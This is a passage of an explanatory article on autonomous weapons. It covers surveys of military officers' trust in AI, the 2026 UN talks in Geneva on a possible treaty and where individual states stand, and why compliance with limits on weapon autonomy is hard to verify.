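Results were more mixed ten years later. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko 2023) is based on an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, where many future generals and admirals study. Each officer read about an AI system used either on the battlefield or for overall strategy, with or without human oversight. Officers gave the most support to battlefield AI without human oversight, though they supported it more than they trusted it.

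Lushenko suspects that officers may feel obliged to accept a kind of warfare they dislike. Officers who believed that other countries' adoption of AI compels the United States to follow also tended to trust the technology more. Lushenko measured that belief rather than assigning it at random, so the trust could have led to the belief. An officer who already trusts AI may find the argument about rivals convincing because it supports what he wants to do.

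In a second study, reported in *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) showed officers descriptions of AI systems that differed in several features at once (nine, according to Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*) to find out which features mattered. Officers trusted a system more if it was precise, served a non-lethal purpose, kept some human control and came under international oversight. The study was about AI that advises on strategy, but Lushenko expects the results to apply to the battlefield too. If he is right, a military that drops human control to keep up with a rival could end up with weapons that its own commanders hesitate to use.

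### Hypothetical rivals and real approvals

Survey respondents face no consequences for their answers, but the officials who conduct the Pentagon's senior review can be held responsible if a weapon they approved kills the wrong people. That could make them more careful than the public, or less careful if they expect more blame for losing a war than for an accident.

Public opposition also has little effect on decisions the public does not hear about, such as the results of those reviews. In 2018, American policy permitted autonomous weapons, although twice as many Americans opposed their use as supported it.

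People might be more willing to give up control in a real war than in a survey, because someone answering questions at home is not short of ammunition or waiting for a drone to arrive. The nine-country study did not include Ukraine, Russia or Israel, where many respondents would have had recent experience of war.

Survey questions also state as fact that other countries are developing the weapons, whereas planners have to guess what Chinese drones are set to do. A cautious report that China might have dropped human control would probably change fewer minds than the surveys suggest. But leaders often state such threats as fact too, as Kennedy did about the missile gap and Trump did in Memorandum 11. Their claims can win support for giving up control whether or not the rival has done so.

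## The United Nations talks on an autonomous weapons treaty

Some Americans who would support building autonomous weapons once a rival had them also want a treaty so that their country won't have to make that choice. Holding back puts a state at less of a disadvantage when its rivals do the same. In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to work on "an instrument" for two more years without deciding whether it will be binding.

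### The forum and its veto

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. States add protocols to it on particular weapons, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. After three informal meetings, the parties set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

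The parties to the CCW decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. This makes it safer for military powers to take part, but it also makes new rules rare. The last protocols that restricted a weapon date from the mid-1990s.

In 2023 the parties asked the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). An instrument could be a treaty or a list of recommendations. The group had to report to the convention's review conference at the end of 2026. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted a binding treaty by that year.

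Under most proposals, states would ban some autonomous weapons outright and regulate the rest, for example by limiting what they may attack, where and for how long. The Red Cross wants the ban to cover weapons with unpredictable effects as well as those that target people.

The UN General Assembly votes by majority, but its resolutions do not bind states. In December 2024 only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*. A year later, in Resolution 80/57, the Assembly asked the CCW parties to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, 163 states backed a call in the Assembly's disarmament committee to negotiate an instrument, according to a Red Cross statement quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Only about 100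 countries supported binding rules in Geneva, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The difference is partly because not every UN member belongs to the CCW, and probably partly because an "instrument" need not be binding.

### What the experts agreed in September

The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. On the last day, Le Poidevin (2026) wrote in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that the report might still fail. The table compares the report with earlier drafts, drawing on Fakti and on the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine transcript of a preparatory meeting held the week after the adoption.

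| Subject | Kept in the report | Dropped from earlier drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Control and human judgment are needed to comply with the law of war | A person must check certain targets that AI has identified |
| Reliability | Measures to reduce risk and bias | Weapons must be predictable, reliable and traceable |
| Changes to a weapon | General legal reviews | New reviews after modification, and human approval of changes to its mission or targets |
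| Responsibility | Nobody can transfer it to a machine | Ethical considerations |

The Washington Post reported, citing three people familiar with the talks, that American and Russian diplomats removed several of these safeguards, according to Fakti. The two delegations, each with about ten lawyers, worked for about 15 hours in closed session. Austria, Brazil, Norway, Ireland and Mexico publicly regretted that the text had been weakened, but did not say who was responsible.

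Delegations also disagreed about how much of the two-part approach the report preserved. Spain and France thought the report kept it, while Cuba said it did not. Brazil noted that the report no longer recognises a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit.

The most useful part of the report may be its working definition of an autonomous weapon, which the group had failed to agree on for a decade. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers intended, according to the United Nations transcript of the last day. On his reading, a drone with an autonomous mode that can be switched on and off would count as autonomous even if its operators always chose the targets. The American directive instead bases its exemptions on how the military intends to use a weapon.

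### One word at half past three in the morning

The review conference opened on 16 November. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that Russia objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, which forced the delegations into informal meetings. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed treaty negotiations. The United States proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026).

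The proposal shrank over the week. The stages come from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

| Time | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate | A binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Negotiate, or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mainly restating existing law |
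| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" | An instrument |

Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and he relied partly on what delegates told him about closed meetings. But the conference president also said that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Delegates told Løvold that the head of the Russian delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

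The United States seems less to blame for November than for September. Diplomats said that Russia deliberately obstructed the talks while the Americans looked for wording everyone could accept, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays the Guardian's reporting.

The expert group now has two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a treaty was still open. Any party can still block a treaty in 2028, because the next decision also needs consensus.

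### Who wants what

The table combines the September statements with accounts of the November conference, including LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). The last two columns help readers test whether states resist limits more when they are at war or think they are behind.

| State | Position on binding rules | At war in 2026 | Where it sees itself as behind |
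|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Opposed, and refused negotiations | Yes | Perhaps strike drones |
| United States | Opposed, prefers guidelines | Yes, with Iran | Numbers, against China |
| Israel | Opposed | Yes | No clear gap |
| India | Wants more discussion first | No | Unclear |
| China | Supports or is open to a protocol | No | Military AI, experience |
| Ukraine | Supports or would accept a protocol | Yes | Soldiers, industry |
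| Iran | Supports or is open to a protocol | Yes | Most conventional weapons |

India's ambassador said that states "inhabit different security realities" and warned against stigmatising new technology. Lex International counts India among the key opponents of negotiations, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*.

Antena 3 lists Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as preferring a non-binding agreement. It also lists France, but France told the September meeting that it could accept a mandate to negotiate, and in November it promoted a mixture of binding and non-binding rules.

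Being at war does not predict a state's position on a treaty well, since Russia and Ukraine are fighting each other and take opposite sides. Military weakness does not predict opposition either. Ukraine and Iran are much weaker than their enemies and are open to a treaty, while the United States and Israel have some of the most advanced armed forces and oppose one.

A weaker state has good reason to want limits on autonomous weapons if its enemy would use them more effectively, because a ban would then protect it. Colombia and China reasoned in much the same way about mines in 1907. The small game doesn't cover the case where the stronger state also leads in autonomy, because it assumes that autonomy helps the weaker side catch up.

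But a state risks little by supporting a treaty in Geneva when other states are certain to block it. China also gives up little, because its definition of an unacceptable weapon would ban almost nothing. States' behaviour under an existing treaty is better evidence, and their record under the landmine ban suggests they are less willing to accept limits than their statements in Geneva imply.

### An agreement that held and one that failed

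The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, adopted in 1995, bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. No army is known to have used such a weapon in battle since, although the protocol has no inspectors. States agreed to the ban before any army depended on these lasers, and they had little military reason to want them, since a soldier close enough to blind an enemy can usually shoot him. The protocol also left armies free to use lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs. Autonomous weapons are harder to ban because armies already use some of them and expect a large advantage from using more.

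The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines worked well for many countries but failed on the borders of Russia, which never joined it. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving, and Le Poidevin attributes the withdrawals to Russian threats. Ukraine announced its exit that summer, although the treaty does not let a withdrawal take effect while the departing state is at war. These states gave up a limit because they felt weaker than a neighbour that had never accepted it. Ukraine's conduct is consistent if it supports rules only when they also bind Russia.

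A treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore be most fragile where a frightened state faces a rival outside it.

### Why autonomy is hard to verify

Nuclear treaties could rely on physical measurements. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside but carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off.

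A drone that waits for human approval can have the same parts as one that does not. Suppose a treaty bans drones that choose their own targets, and 5 percent of a country's 10,000 drones break the rule. Inspectors check 100 at random. If the violation were a forbidden part, they would have a more than 99 percent chance of finding at least one such drone. If it is a setting that the country turns off before they arrive, they will find none, even if they open every drone. A software update could also make the other 9,500 drones break the rule the day after the inspectors leave.

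Inspecting the code would not solve this, because a state could replace it afterwards. A rival would also learn what the software looks for, and therefore how to hide from it, as Zaporizhzhia tried to do with its propane tanks. In September Turkey put on record that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data. Fujimoto and Benz add that researchers do not yet have methods for examining a neural network that would give conclusive evidence acceptable to all experts.

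The chair's definition helps a little, since inspectors would need to establish only what a weapon can do, regardless of its mode. But new software could give almost any drone with a camera and a good enough computer the ability to operate autonomously. The definition would cover very many drones if read strictly and would miss the ones that matter if read loosely.

Imperfect checks can be enough. In the small game, two equal states with a *c* of 1.5 keep control if each thinks the other is probably keeping it too, and modest evidence might convince them of that. With a *c* of 0.5, a state gains 0.5 by cheating on a rival that keeps its promise, so only a penalty will stop it. If others detect half of all cheating, the penalty has to exceed 1. If they detect a tenth, it has to exceed 5, which is larger than any other payoff in the game.

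### Rules that leave evidence

Supporters of a treaty reply that it could regulate what outsiders can observe. It might allow autonomous weapons to attack only military objects such as radars or missiles, within a declared area and for a limited time. Investigators could then check a strike against these limits without reading the weapon's code. A dead pedestrian, or a wreck far outside the area, would be evidence of a violation or at least of a malfunction. The 1907 one-hour rule on drifting mines was a limit of this kind.

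Investigators could also use wrecks to check a requirement that a person can always stop the weapon. Stopping it requires a communications link, so a weapon with neither an antenna nor a cable could not have met the requirement. Investigators recognised that the Molniya drones in Zaporizhzhia were flying without an operator because they had neither. All such evidence comes from strikes that have already happened, so the United States could not learn anything from it about a Chinese swarm that has never been used.

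States could also keep records of who approved each strike and on what information. A military could publish a digital fingerprint of each record at the time (a short code calculated from the file, which changes if anyone edits it) and reveal the record itself only if somebody questioned the strike. The fingerprint would prove that nobody had changed the record since, but not that it was true to begin with. Drones without a link would pose the same difficulty as they do under the US Senate's record-keeping rule. A record system like this would depend on traceability, which the September report dropped as a requirement.

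Some proposed measures would not limit the weapons. The United States has proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law of war to them, and India also wants states to compare their practice. Fujimoto and Benz suggest confidence-building measures of this type because it may be too early for formal AI arms control. For instance, an account of China's approval process would give American planners information to weigh against their suspicions, although they would have to trust China that it was accurate.

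### Is existing law enough?

Russia told the September meeting that the law of war fully applies to autonomous weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for more restrictions. It said each state should choose its own methods of human control. Turkey accepted the report only on the understanding that its references to control create no standards beyond existing law.

There are good reasons for this view. The law already requires armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. Commanders remain responsible for an unlawful strike. If the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia was not a military target, attacking it was unlawful whether a pilot or software chose the tanks. New rules might also become outdated quickly, or imply that conduct they don't mention is allowed.

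Opponents reply that the general rules leave particular questions unsettled. Austria warned that without common rules each country will develop its own interpretation. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where, and that the law does not specify how much of this a commander has to know. The Red Cross also objects to machines selecting enemy soldiers who are lawful targets, which the law now permits. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told KPBS that better technology cannot fix this problem.

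The important difference for an arms race is how much a rival can learn from a state's promise. A state that promises to obey existing law may decide that the law doesn't require human control over individual strikes, so its rival learns very little from the promise. Detailed rules would at least establish what counts as breaking them.

### What the campaigners achieved

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots started with a handful of organisations and now has more than 300. Within a few years, it helped bring the issue to the United Nations, when many governments had barely considered it. According to its August 2026 briefing (Stop Killer Robots, 2026), 66 of the 128 CCW parties are ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text.

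Some arms control scholars who favour limits think this success had a drawback. Campaigners concentrated on legal and moral arguments, which had worked against landmines and cluster munitions. Those arguments convinced many states that were not planning to build autonomous weapons, but had less effect on the states that were. These scholars think campaigners should have spent more time on security, and above all on the danger that armies that adopt fighting at machine speed will lose control of it.

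The seven sponsors of the November proposal fit this criticism, since none of them is a leading military power. But security arguments probably would not have moved Russia, which resisted even the word "negotiate". Security arguments also depend more on verification than moral ones do. A government that thinks it is wrong for machines to kill people can give up the weapons on its own, but one that gives them up to slow an arms race needs some assurance that its rivals have done the same.

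### A treaty without the military powers

States that want a treaty could leave the CCW and write one by themselves, as they did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Løvold thinks they now have to. In den Bosch warned in March that some states might leave, and in September South Africa, South Korea and India argued against splitting the talks.

Such a treaty would not need Russian or American consent. It could stigmatize the weapons and discourage companies in member states from supplying them, which would raise the cost *c* even for some governments outside the treaty. But Singapore's delegate pointed out that a treaty without the states most able to develop and use these weapons would hardly be effective. It would not reassure Ukraine about Russia or the United States about China.

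Two rivals might gain more from an understanding with each other than from a treaty among a hundred other states. Antena 3 reported that, according to American officials, Xi Jinping and Trump discussed human control of autonomous weapons when they met during the week of the review conference. The two countries' 2024 statement on nuclear weapons could serve as a model, but it has no means of verification either.
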